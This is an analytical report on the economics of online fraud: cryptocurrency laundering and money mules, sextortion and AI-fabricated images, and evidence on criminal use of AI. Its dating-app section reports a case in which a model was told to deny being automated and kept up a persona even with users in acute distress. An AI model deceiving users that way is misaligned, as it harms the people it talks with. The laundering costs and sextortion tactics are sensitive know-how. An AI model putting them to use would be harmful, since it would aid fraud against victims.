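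Groups that collect money by bank transfer need accounts that investigators can't easily link to them. Many of these accounts belong to money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Some do this knowingly, and others are victims themselves. In March 2025, a fraudulent email told an elderly property buyer in Missouri to wire over $1.3 million. The FBI learned that the owner of the receiving account was the victim of another scam and had been told by its organizers to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Both cases involved business email fraud, but romance fraudsters also trick victims into laundering money.

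Cryptocurrency lets the group skip the receiving bank. Griffin and Mei followed the payments of an American man of about 60 who had taken his pension as a lump sum and lost around $465,000. He bought cryptocurrency at Coinbase and sent it to the scammers' addresses. The scammers exchanged it through Tokenlon, a service that swaps cryptocurrencies without holding customers' accounts. Most of the money that passed through this network ended up as Tether, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar. After moving through many addresses, most of it reached accounts at the exchange Binance. Many other people's payments had arrived at one of the addresses his money passed through, often within twelve hours of leaving an exchange.

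These transfers cost about 0.33% of the money that reached exchange accounts, or roughly $1,500 on $465,000. For comparison, Griffin and Mei cite research that put the cost of moving euro banknotes from Europe to Colombia at 7% to 16%. The 0.33% figure excludes the cost of getting money into and out of the exchanges, where the group has to deal with people who know its cryptocurrency may be stolen.

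A January 2026 Chainalysis report chapter, which Asia Times reprinted, describes Chinese-language networks that advertise on Telegram and handle over 10% of the money stolen in romance baiting. Some of their brokers recruit people to rent out their bank or exchange accounts, and warn in the ads that the account holders alone will face the legal consequences. Teams of mules then move the money between accounts, withdraw cash from ATMs or meet customers in person. Other brokers exchange cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity.

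Some sellers offer openly tainted cryptocurrency at a discount, sometimes of 10% to 20%. Their systems are largely automatic, and in late 2025 they cleared transfers of over $10,000 in 1.6 minutes on average. Mule networks are slower and less predictable because a person has to make each transfer. One operator charged about $4,220 extra for a long-distance trip.

Chinese capital controls help these networks find customers. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, explains that wealthy people want to get money out of China and criminals want to get rid of money abroad. A broker can, for example, give the criminals' dollars to a businessman overseas and pay the criminals with the businessman's yuan in China, without moving money across the border.

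| Step | Cost to the group | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and swapping cryptocurrency | About 0.33% | Often under 12 hours to a collecting address |
| Selling tainted cryptocurrency at a discount | Sometimes 10–20% | 1.6 minutes on average for transfers over $10,000 |
| Mule networks | A cut of the money | Varies, because people make the transfers |

Suppose victims pay a group $100,000. If the company that issues the currency freezes 14%, as in the $2,000 investor's case, and the group sells the rest at a 15% discount, it keeps about $73,000, close to the invented group's 70%. Groups that can use exchange accounts directly may keep more.

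For a worker who brings in $10,000 a month, a discount of 10% to 20% costs the group $1,000 to $2,000. The most expensive compound worker in the earlier estimates costs $1,200. A group that sells its proceeds at this discount may therefore spend more on laundering than on the conversations with victims.

### The banks behind email spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied another online business, email spam, to find the step spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, some of it from infected computers they ran themselves. Their software visited the sites and grouped those that belonged to the same sellers of medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders.

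The researchers obtained card payment details for 76 purchases, which showed that only 13 banks had taken the money on the shops' behalf. When they weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60%.

Domain registration was also concentrated, and a single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains in the spam. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged each step by the cost of replacing it and the revenue spammers would lose in the meantime. Opening a new bank account to take card payments required checks that took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider that could arrange one in less than five days. They kept buying for four months after the study and saw only one new bank.

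One proposal for disrupting spam sales was for American card issuers to refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than spammers could find new banks. The proposal was untested, and spammers had recovered from serious blows before, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

### Is cash-out as concentrated today?

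Tether made up 78% of the $1.7 trillion that moved through the addresses Griffin and Mei linked to scammers. That total counts the same money each time it moves. Large transfers usually went to accounts at three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and OKX. Scammers may also have accounted for over 57% of Tokenlon's transactions in 2022 and 2023.

Despite these figures, the exchanges differ from the three banks. A spam shop needed a bank that would take it on as a merchant, and even had to deliver its goods, because it could lose the account if customers demanded refunds from their card companies. A scam group needs only an account in someone else's name, and can rent another if the exchange closes it. Victims can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so their complaints put much less pressure on whoever receives the money.

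Chainalysis saw the use of exchanges to launder romance-baiting money decline steadily as the Chinese-language networks grew. It suggests that scammers may be avoiding exchanges because exchanges can freeze funds.

The networks' advertising was concentrated too. Vendors find customers on guarantee marketplaces, which hold a buyer's payment until the vendor delivers. Huione and Xinbi dominated this business for years. The US Treasury designated Huione's parent group a major money-laundering concern, and Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts. But according to Asia Times, Huione's vendors carried on elsewhere without interruption because most already advertised in several places. By Levchenko and colleagues' standard, a marketplace is more like a domain name than a bank, because closing one does little harm to the vendors.

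Nobody knows the networks' true share of the market. Chainalysis estimates that they processed $16.1 billion in 2025 through more than 1,799 active wallets. TRM Labs, another analysis firm, estimates over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*.

Tether may be the closest equivalent to the three banks, because one company can freeze the coins at any address. Some scammers already swap into DAI, a stablecoin that many users believe the authorities can't freeze. If Tether froze more scam money, more scammers would probably switch, though they would need brokers willing to take DAI in large amounts.

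### What AI could make easier

Generated documents and faces could help a group open accounts without recruiting mules. Maimon found suppliers selling forged passports, military IDs and financial statements, and fraudsters using generative AI to invent identities for social media profiles. iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025* lists forged documents among the uses of AI the FBI reported. Neither source shows how often a forged document passes a bank's or an exchange's identity check.

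Banks are harder to fool than victims because they can ask customers to move on camera and run detection software like that in Firc and colleagues' experiment, which someone in love with a persona probably won't do. Criminals can also avoid forgery by renting an account from a real person, who can pass the check.

Forgery would save the most, relative to the payment, in frauds with small payments. If a mule account costs $500 and a forged one costs $50, the saving is less than 4% of a $12,000 payment. In the furniture fraud, it takes eight $70 payments to cover the cost of a mule account, but only one to cover the cost of a forged account. The cheaper account would not help if banks closed it before the first payment arrived.

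Language models could also recruit mules and write their instructions. They would save little on moving cryptocurrency, which already costs about a third of a percent. Some of the work is physical, such as withdrawing cash and meeting buyers. In 2025, IC3 received about 725 complaints of scams in which a courier collected cash or gold from the victim, with losses averaging $430,000.

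## Sextortion and the effect of synthetic images

Sextortion brings in far less per victim than romance fraud. The FBI reports that IC3 received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025 and that complainants who gave their age lost an average of $688, including those who paid nothing. The average romance-fraud complaint involved about $40,000. Crews can still profit from the smaller sums because a sextortion case takes hours, sometimes minutes, instead of weeks.

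### Who the victims are and what they pay

| Age of complainant | Sextortion complaints, 2025 | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People under 20 filed 18% of these complaints but accounted for 3% of the losses, while people aged 60 and over filed fewer than 10% and lost a third of the money. Offenders evidently take whatever a victim can pay. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, says that offenders open with a high demand and then haggle. Minors may end up paying $10 to $50, and adults typically pay $500 to $2,500.

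Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) gives somewhat higher figures for children. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software, analyzed reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received between August 2020 and August 2023. NCMEC is the US nonprofit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. Among reports that gave amounts, the median demand was $390 and the median payment was $100.

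Among the reported child victims whose age and sex NCMEC knew, 90% were boys aged 14 to 17. Offenders usually pose as girls of about the same age. But most victims of financial sextortion are probably adults. People in their twenties filed the most complaints with IC3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection studied victims' posts on Reddit and found that 98% of the victims were male and only 38% were under 18.

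Reports of financial sextortion of children nearly doubled in two years. NCMEC received 26,718 in 2023 (NCMEC, *Where is Sextortion Happening?*, 2024), more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). Some of the rise may come from better reporting, because a US law passed in 2024 requires platforms to report the online enticement of children, the category in which NCMEC counts sextortion.

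IC3 also passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025. The FBI does not say how many of these concerned sextortion.

According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion. Financial losses are a poor measure of this harm. Complainants aged 17 or younger reported $468,831 in losses to extortion of all kinds in 2025, an average of $91 each.

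### What happens after a payment

It's hard to tell how many victims pay. In Thorn's data, 38% of the reports that described the effect on the victim mentioned a payment, but only 9% of all reports described any effect. Victims who paid have more to describe, so the share of all victims who pay may well be lower than 38%.

Paying often leads to another demand. In Thorn's data, 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands, compared with 93% in the Canadian study of Reddit posts. Thorn's figure is probably too low because some reports reached NCMEC before the offender had time to ask again, and the Canadian figure is probably too high because victims whose blackmailer went away have less reason to post.

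A second demand takes the offender almost no effort, because the offender still has the image and already knows that the victim will pay and how. A kidnapper who wants other families to pay needs a reputation for releasing hostages, but sextortion victims don't know who else an offender has threatened or whether the offender kept earlier promises. They therefore have little reason to trust a promise to delete the image.

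The crew also has little reason to carry out its threat, because publishing the image earns nothing and ends its leverage over the victim. Thorn found 1,837 reports that named a platform where the offender threatened to post the image, and 102 of them (6%) confirmed that the offender had done so. The 6% is a minimum, because some victims would not have known yet.

### Small crews

Most perpetrators are individuals or small groups, according to FinCEN, and many are in West Africa or the Philippines. Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire accounted for 47% of the cases in Thorn's study, according to Pluboard's *Nigeria, Ivory Coast lead in sextortion globally, says new report*. FinCEN's ranking, based on suspicious payments, puts Côte d'Ivoire first and the United States second, though the American accounts probably belong mostly to money mules.

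Thorn sees signs of organized groups, because offenders sent many different children threats with identical wording. The two views are compatible, because crews that have never met could be using the same text. Maimon found scripts for sale in online markets, and Thorn cites a study that found instructional videos on sextortion. *Online sextortion*, a study of a decade of victims' reports, also found that tactics were "remarkably standardised".

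A small crew can still handle many victims. US prosecutors allege that six people in Delaware and Côte d'Ivoire tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people, mostly young men, and got about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. At $500 a payment, that $1.9 million would be about 3,800 payments.

The case of Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers from Lagos, shows the work sextortion involves. In their plea agreements, they admitted targeting more than 100 people, including at least 11 minors. They bought hacked social media accounts and posed as young women. They looked up where each victim lived and studied or worked, and who their family and friends were. After persuading a victim to send a sexual image, they combined it with pictures of the victim's school, family and friends, and threatened to send the result to those people unless the victim paid. One victim, a 17-year-old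 high school student, died in March 2022. A US court sentenced each brother to 17 and a half years in prison.

### Four limits on a crew's income

The brothers first had to get an image. Thorn found that in 82% of the reports that explained how the offender got the image, the child had responded to an offer to exchange pictures or to undress together on video. To get an image this way, the offender has to hold a conversation with the child, and many of these conversations end without one.

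A crew also has to find the victim's contacts, because a threat to show a picture to classmates or parents frightens people much more than a threat to show it to strangers. Social media accounts often list these contacts openly. Offenders threatened to post images on Instagram more often than on any other platform, and 81% of the reports that named a place where an image had appeared mentioned Instagram.

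The victim must also believe the threat, which depends on pressure as much as evidence. In 38% of the reports with chat logs, the offender exaggerated the consequences, for example by claiming that the child's life would be ruined. Some set countdowns or threatened to post the image if the child left the call. This pressure keeps victims from asking anyone for help, but it takes up the offender's time because someone has to stay in the chat.

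The last limit is the scammer's ability to collect payment. A boy of 15 may have no bank account and very little money. Gift cards and the payment app Cash App each made up about a quarter of the payment methods in Thorn's reports. Adults can send more, usually to a money mule who keeps about 20%.

### What a fabricated image changes

Software can now generate a sexual image of someone from an ordinary photograph. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Traces of Abuse*, compare sextortion before and after this change. Previously, the offender had to chat with the victim and obtain an image before making a threat. An offender who fabricates the image can skip this step and needs only a photograph and a way to reach the victim, and public social media accounts often provide both. As far as Wyss and colleagues know, the payment stage has not changed.

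In an invented example with adult victims, a crew member has to hold 20 conversations of 15 minutes each to get one image, then spends an hour finding contacts and making demands, so each threat takes six hours. Fabricating the image cuts this to one hour, so the crew earns as much per hour if a sixth as many victims pay. If 38% pay when the image is real, about 6% would be enough when it is fabricated.

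It is unknown whether 6% would pay. A victim who never sent an image can truthfully say the extortionist's image is fake, and may find that easier to tell a parent or an employer. But friends who receive the image may not believe the denial, and some pictures humiliate a person even when everyone knows software made them. As more people learn about such software, victims of real images may also be able to claim that theirs are fake, which would weaken both threats that use real images and threats that use fake ones.

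Language models could save the same hours by holding the 20 conversations for a few cents each. Getting a real image would then also take the crew only an hour of work, and more people will pay to keep a real image private than a fabricated one. A crew with a capable chat model would have little reason to fabricate images of people who would send a real one. Fabrication would be more useful against the much larger group of people who would never send an image to a stranger. It could also change who the victims are. Today's victims are mostly men and boys, while sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

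Language models would help less with the threats, because crews already copy those from scripts. They would help more with translation, as they do in romance baiting, though crews already work across borders. In Thorn's data, 36% of the reports with chat logs involved a language other than English, most often French. A model could also keep pressuring dozens of victims at once, which a crew of three can't do.

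The provider of a closed model may notice an extortion demand more easily than a friendly chat and ban the account, but a crew could avoid this by using an open-weight model.

Fabrication also makes offenders harder to catch. Wyss and colleagues point out that shorter contact gives an offender fewer chances to reveal identifying information, and that most victims used to be in contact with the offender on at least two platforms, each of which held different information about the account. The image generator may keep its own records, but investigators need a suspect before they can look for them.

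### How often the images are fabricated

Only 31% of the reports Thorn studied explained how the offender got the image. In 11% of those, or about 3% of all reports, the child described a fake. Most of these fakes were made without AI. The offender typically showed the child's face next to a nude picture of someone else, with the head out of frame, and claimed the child had sent both. Thorn took the children at their word, but notes that some may have said an image was fake or stolen because they were ashamed of having sent it.

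The FBI's figures are more recent but less specific. Of the 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, 1,764 (2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million. These figures cover every kind of extortion and every use of AI, and they leave out victims who didn't realize AI was involved. The FBI also describes cases in which an offender's first message is a threat to release a picture of a child. A fabricated image would make this threat more convincing, but the FBI does not give the number of such cases.

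The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If that rate holds for whole populations, millions of people have been affected, but perhaps few of them received a demand for money. NCMEC says that the people who use "nudify" apps, which generate a nude image from a clothed photograph, are often the victim's classmates, who may want to humiliate them.

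As far as anyone has measured, the images in reported sextortion cases are still mostly real. The only breakdown of how offenders obtained them ends in August 2023. Fabricating a convincing image took more skill then than it does now, so the share of fabricated images may have risen a good deal since.

### Extortion by mass email

Extortion without any conversation has been common since 2018. Spammers email millions of people, falsely claim to have hacked the recipients' computers and filmed them watching pornography, and demand payment in Bitcoin. These emails take almost no labor, and their earnings show how much a threat can bring in without an image or a relationship.

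*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studied 4.34 million sextortion emails that a commercial spam filter caught between October 2018 and February 2019. The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, 245 of which had received money. The researchers added other addresses that seemed to belong to the same owners, left out transfers between the spammers' own addresses, and counted only payments close to the amounts the emails demanded.

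They found about 2,300 payments over 11 months, worth between $1.30 million and $1.35 million in total, or about $577 per payment and $120,000 a month. About 88% of the money went to one connected group of addresses, so a single person or organization probably controlled most of it. These spammers needed no bank, website or goods, unlike the spam shops that Levchenko and colleagues studied.

Nobody can calculate the share of recipients who paid, because the filter blocked every email in the sample and the payers must have received other copies. The share could be tiny and still cover the cost of sending the emails. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite prices of $100 to $500 per million emails, so one payment per million recipients would cover even the highest price. If the spammers sent 100 million emails a month, which is an invented figure, about one recipient in 470,000 paid.

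The emails contained little persuasive content. Many quoted one of the recipient's passwords as proof of a hack, and about half of the passwords the researchers checked had appeared in public data breaches. Emails with a password or phone number did not demand more money than those without. English-language emails demanded more than most others. The spammers used the same Bitcoin addresses for different emails, so they could not easily tell which version worked best.

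Other analysts have traced payments from later or overlapping campaigns. The security firm Digital Shadows found $332,000 in payments linked to a sample of 792,000 emails, an average of $540 per victim, according to The Next Web's *Blackmailers made $332,000 in Bitcoin during ‘sextortion’ scam* (2019). That average is close to Paquet-Clouston and colleagues' figure. Sophos' *Following the money in a massive “sextortion” spam scheme* covers emails from September 2019 to January 2020, and Kopriva's *A quick look at sextortion at scale* (2025) covers emails from June 2021 to August 2025.

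| Analysis | Emails | Money received | Addresses that received money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | 4.34 million | $1.30–1.35 million in 11 months | 245 of 12,533 (2%) |
| Digital Shadows, via The Next Web | 792,000 | $332,000 | 92 |
| Sophos | Millions | $473,000 in five months | 328 of nearly 50,000 (0.7%) |
| Kopriva | 1,909 | About $1.9 million at September 2025 prices | 148 of 205 (72%) |

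The last column depends on how many payment addresses the spammers used, so it does not measure the share of recipients who paid. If a spammer puts a new address in every email, most addresses will receive nothing, but an address used in a million emails needs only one person to pay for it to count as having received money. Sophos says that only half a percent of each batch of messages convinced recipients to pay, but that figure comes from the share of addresses that received money. The true share of recipients who paid was almost certainly far lower.

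Kopriva wondered whether people were becoming less willing to pay, because 40% of the addresses in an earlier sample from the most recent year had received nothing, compared with 28% in the full set. But the earlier sample had only 21 emails, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The median demand across the full set was $1,370, which suggests that the spammers don't believe people will pay only small sums.

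A fabricated image would give these emails the evidence they lack but make them much more expensive to send. If each image costs 5 cents, a million emails cost about $50,000 instead of at most $500, and the spammer needs nearly 90 victims to pay $577 to cover this, instead of one. The spammer also has to match each email address to a photograph of its owner and to people the owner knows, and mass email is cheap because it skips this work. So fabricated images are more likely to suit crews that already look up their victims on social media.

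### Defenses

Some defenses make it harder for a crew to reach people and find their contacts. According to Thorn, Meta tightened its default message settings for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook in January 2024. Instagram says it hides follower lists from accounts that behave like scammers. Both measures work against fabricated images as well as real ones, because either way a crew has to contact the victim and find people it can threaten to send the images to. A crew can still look up contacts elsewhere, as the Ogoshi brothers did, but the time this takes may not be worth a $50 payment.

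No one has shown how much these settings help. Thorn says the platforms' changes need more research. NCMEC's count of financial sextortion reports kept rising after 2024, but the new reporting law may explain part of the increase. According to NCMEC, offenders have also adapted by moving conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly. Some of these apps submit few or no reports.

Some apps detect nude images, blur them and warn teenagers before they send one. This can interrupt the offender when the crime depends on a quick decision. But it only helps when the victim is about to send a real image, so it would be much less useful if crews began to fabricate images instead.

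A matching service can limit where an existing image spreads. NCMEC runs a free service called Take It Down for people whose sexual images date from before they turned 18. It turns each image into a digital fingerprint, and participating platforms look for files that match. In 2025 people made more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. Platforms take part voluntarily, and they can't check messages on encrypted apps. A crew that fabricates images can also generate a new one with a different fingerprint whenever a platform blocks the previous one.

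Removal is also slow. Companies take an average of 2.6 days to take down an image after NCMEC asks them to, while an offender may demand money within minutes. Even so, a victim who knows that platforms will block or remove the image has less reason to pay. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law with the same name as the service, makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish such images, whether real or fabricated. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

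Laws against nudify apps are meant to reduce the supply of fabricated images. Removing the apps from app stores and search results would probably stop many students who use them on impulse against classmates. It would do less to stop sextortion crews abroad, who can use open-weight image models and are already committing a far more serious crime. Even if a ban raised the cost of an image from 5 cents to $5, that would be only 1% of a $500 extortion payment.

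FinCEN and NCMEC advise victims not to pay, to keep the messages, to block and report the account, and to ask someone for help. NCMEC urges children to get help before they decide anything. It also says that paying rarely stops the blackmail, which is consistent with the Canadian study and with the offender's incentives. Some offenders do publish the images when victims refuse, but paying doesn't remove that risk. The advice works equally well for real and fabricated images. If fewer people paid, crews would earn less per hour of work, whatever software they used.

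A frightened 15-year-old with a countdown on the screen may not remember advice from a school assembly. Showing the advice in the app when a stranger asks for a picture would probably help more, as would parents saying beforehand that they won't be angry. Many victims do ask for help. Among public reports where NCMEC knew who was reporting, 94% came from the child or a parent, and most of those came from the child.

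Arrests can stop a crew entirely, but few crews face them. Between October 2021 and July 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, received 8,483 tips about sextortion and made 232 arrests, about one for every 37 tips. These cases had led to 16 convictions, though some were probably still in court. In 2025, the FBI sent more staff and resources to Nigeria under Operation Artemis.

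Sextortion groups that fabricate images will leave investigators less evidence, but they still have to collect the money. In one Nigerian scheme, US prosecutors charged five people in the United States with laundering the payments, and all five pleaded guilty.

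## How far criminal groups have adopted these tools

Only 2% of the extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. Yet all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their scam operations used ChatGPT in daily work. Both figures can be right because victims can't see the scammer's screen. Evidence about adoption comes from workers, software, AI companies, victims and payment records, and each source misses a different part of the industry.

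A language model assists a chat worker if a person still approves each message before it goes out, and replaces the worker if nobody does. A scam compound that uses models only as assistants still needs dormitories, guards and recruiters, though perhaps for fewer people, while a group that has replaced its chat workers needs hardly any of these.

### What workers describe

From late 2024, insiders described a standard routine to Gressel and colleagues. After weeks of training, a worker opened ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides the user's location, and copied text between ChatGPT and the chat with the victim. Of the 34 insiders, 30 mentioned the VPN. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

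Workers used ChatGPT mainly to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. The paper classes these uses as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the interviewees (26 or more of the 34) reported each one. It classes three other practices as emerging, meaning that fewer than 35% (at most 11 people) reported each one: generating varied opening messages, sharing libraries of instructions that had worked well, and having one worker handle several victims at once while a model drafted all the replies.

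The researchers had heard of groups automating the contact stage, and over the previous year they saw more automation there and in the first part of the trust stage. No insider described a system that ran the whole trust stage or a whole fraud.

The researchers found their 34 interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and their own contacts, and several may have worked for the same company, so they were not a random sample of scam workers. If they had been, we could say with 95% confidence that more than 91% of all scam workers used ChatGPT daily. The true share could be lower, though it is probably not small.

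The interviews provide much less evidence about full automation. Even if the 34 interviewees were a random sample, up to 8% of workers could have seen a fully automated system without any interviewee mentioning it. How the researchers found people matters more. Of the 145 insiders in the whole study, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. An operation that had replaced its chat workers would have no trafficked chat workers to escape and talk to researchers.

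Senior staff would know about such a system, and the researchers interviewed some of them. An AI specialist at one syndicate told them in November 2024 that language models kept targets engaged, adding, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." The specialist seems to be describing a tool that assists staff.

### What the software can do

Di Girolamo and the Associated Press asked scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines which programs they used. Di Girolamo then downloaded some of the programs and examined their code, a useful check on the interviews because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

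One program translates chats through four services, including ChatGPT and Google Translate. It also has a role-playing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker can give the chatbot facts about a profession, and it suggests replies that someone in that profession might write. Overseers can translate any recorded chat into Chinese to check conversations in languages they don't speak.

Another program brings 15 messaging and social media platforms into one window. It uses OpenAI's models to write automatic replies and suggest follow-ups. In a 2024 advertisement for a freelance engineer, the developers asked for a feature that would show whether a colleague had already contacted the same target. The program also tracks changes in the emotional tone of a target's replies, which a manager could use to judge how well a worker is doing.

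A third program monitors the workers. It takes screenshots of their desktops, records their hours and uses a model to write reports on their behavior. Its code can connect to more than 20 models and model providers from the United States, France and China, so a customer who loses access to one can switch to another.

These findings show that developers have built commercial models into tools that scammers use, but not how many scammers use them or how often. A program that can call 20 models may call only one. Di Girolamo could read only part of the code, and encryption hid most of the multi-platform program. He thinks the sellers may have designed the tools for scammers, because they took payment in cryptocurrency, advertised on Telegram and offered ways to hide the user's identity. He thinks this even though they also advertised to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and an honest exporter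 might want translation and a list of customers too.

The programs mostly assist workers. The automatic replies come closer to replacing them, although many ordinary businesses use those too. The monitoring program, which captures images of workers' desktops, is the best evidence that compounds still depended on people, because a company that had replaced its chat workers would not need it.

The company behind the monitoring and multi-platform programs closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had damaged its servers. Di Girolamo could not establish whether this was true or whether police pressure had contributed.

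### What AI companies see

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, which seemed to belong to scammers in Cambodia. The users mostly had ChatGPT translate short chat messages from Chinese into Japanese or English, and the replies back into Chinese. Sometimes they asked for a particular tone, such as a flirty young woman's, and supplied the persona's job, hobbies and education. The biography usually included dabbling in online investment.

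The scammers also used AI to write comments on strangers' social media posts. They looked for men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical jobs, and frequently replied to posts about golf. Some of those posts were months or years old. At least some of the personas' photographs were stolen from real models or influencers.

Many attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to go away, and some comments got no response. Other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had sent the money.

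This independent account closely matches what the insiders told Gressel and colleagues. Together, the two accounts are strong evidence that by early 2025 scammers routinely used language models to translate and draft messages.

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that criminals were using AI at every stage of fraud, for example to analyze stolen data and create false identities. The company had seen some criminal use AI at each stage, but this doesn't show that any one group had automated them all. That year the company also found someone running a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers, which a small group could use without building anything.

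AI companies' reports can't show how common criminal use of these tools is. Each company sees only the use of its own models and reports only the accounts it catches, so a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers never appears in these reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company found and are not typical.

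### Dating apps staffed mostly by software

The fake dating apps described in the 2026 report are the clearest known case of replacement. A studio based in China used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build more than 20 dating apps and play most of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, mainly in the United States.

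That is about 169,000 messages a day. If a person can write 1,000 a day, as in the earlier estimates, the software matched the output of about 169 people, or nearly two-thirds of the Myanmar division's 260 chat workers. But messages were less frequent than in a courtship. Each user accounted for at most 94 over the two weeks, or about seven a day, while Jean Booth's exchange with Donnie averaged 44 a day.

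The personas' conversations followed a fixed sequence of stages. The studio told the model never to admit that it was automated and to make excuses when users asked for photographs or video calls. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, and kept a list of users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The studio still needed people to take the live video calls and follow users back on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. It recruited these workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed, with about one real person for every three AI personas. The workers also chatted with users by tapping one of three replies that another company's model wrote for each message. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

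Anthropic does not say how many people did this work. If the three-to-one mix held across all the profiles, nearly 1,600 people did it, five times the staff of the Myanmar division. Many may have worked only a few minutes a day.

| Task | Scam compound | Dating-app studio |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Workers message strangers on other companies' platforms | Users install the app |
| Writing messages | Workers, with a model's help | A model for most profiles; real people tap suggested replies for the rest |
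| Proving the persona is real | Hired models take video calls, often with face swaps | The real people on the app take video calls |
| Taking the money | Closers and a fake investment platform | The app charges for more messages and matches |
| Employing people | Workers live on site, often after traffickers deceived them | People join by invitation and earn money for each task |

Software held most of the studio's conversations, and people stepped in for tasks it couldn't do, whereas in a compound people hold the conversations with help from software. The studio didn't need closers because it never had to persuade anyone to hand over their savings. Users who ran out of free messages bought more in small amounts, much like the customers of the dating sites that the ICIJ journalists investigated.

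The cost of the messages is therefore easy to cover. At one cent a message, the early 2025 price of a leading model, two weeks of messages would have cost $23,600, or 94 cents per user. The ICIJ sites charge that much for about two minutes of chat. Human writers paid at the dating-site supervisor's rate would have cost about $31,000, so the studio saved little on wages at that price. It probably gained more by not having to find, train and manage 169 people who could write to Americans in English.

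Nobody outside the studio knows how much users lost. The 凤凰网 report *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave no loss figures, did not name the studio and did not say whether any user had gone to the police. The case shows that a model can keep tens of thousands of people chatting, but not how profitable that is. It also provides little evidence about whether a model could get someone to invest $250,000, as A.H. did.

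The possible harms went beyond money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The model identified the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the persona.

Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures* describes a similar business, in which social media accounts posted AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of fake dating candidates to draw people to 26 dating-themed websites. Visitors risked paying fees and losing control of their personal data.

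### What victims notice

The FBI's annual report on internet crime has a separate AI category for the first time in its 25 years, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. In 2025 the category covered 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Because the category is new, it can't show a trend.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of that type's losses |
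|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The shares in the table may be somewhat low. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, but its list of AI complaints by type adds up to only 13,496, about 60% of the total.

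The category is also too low because it depends on victims mentioning AI, and a victim who receives a well-written message can't tell that a model wrote or translated it. If the scammers behind just half of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud used ChatGPT as the insiders did, those losses would come to $3.6 billion, nearly six times the AI losses recorded for all investment fraud. The FBI thinks that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the agency's warning that the figures could be understated.

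Victims are more likely to suspect AI when they hear or see something odd. The FBI puts 2025 losses at just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. That is much less than the losses to investment fraud.

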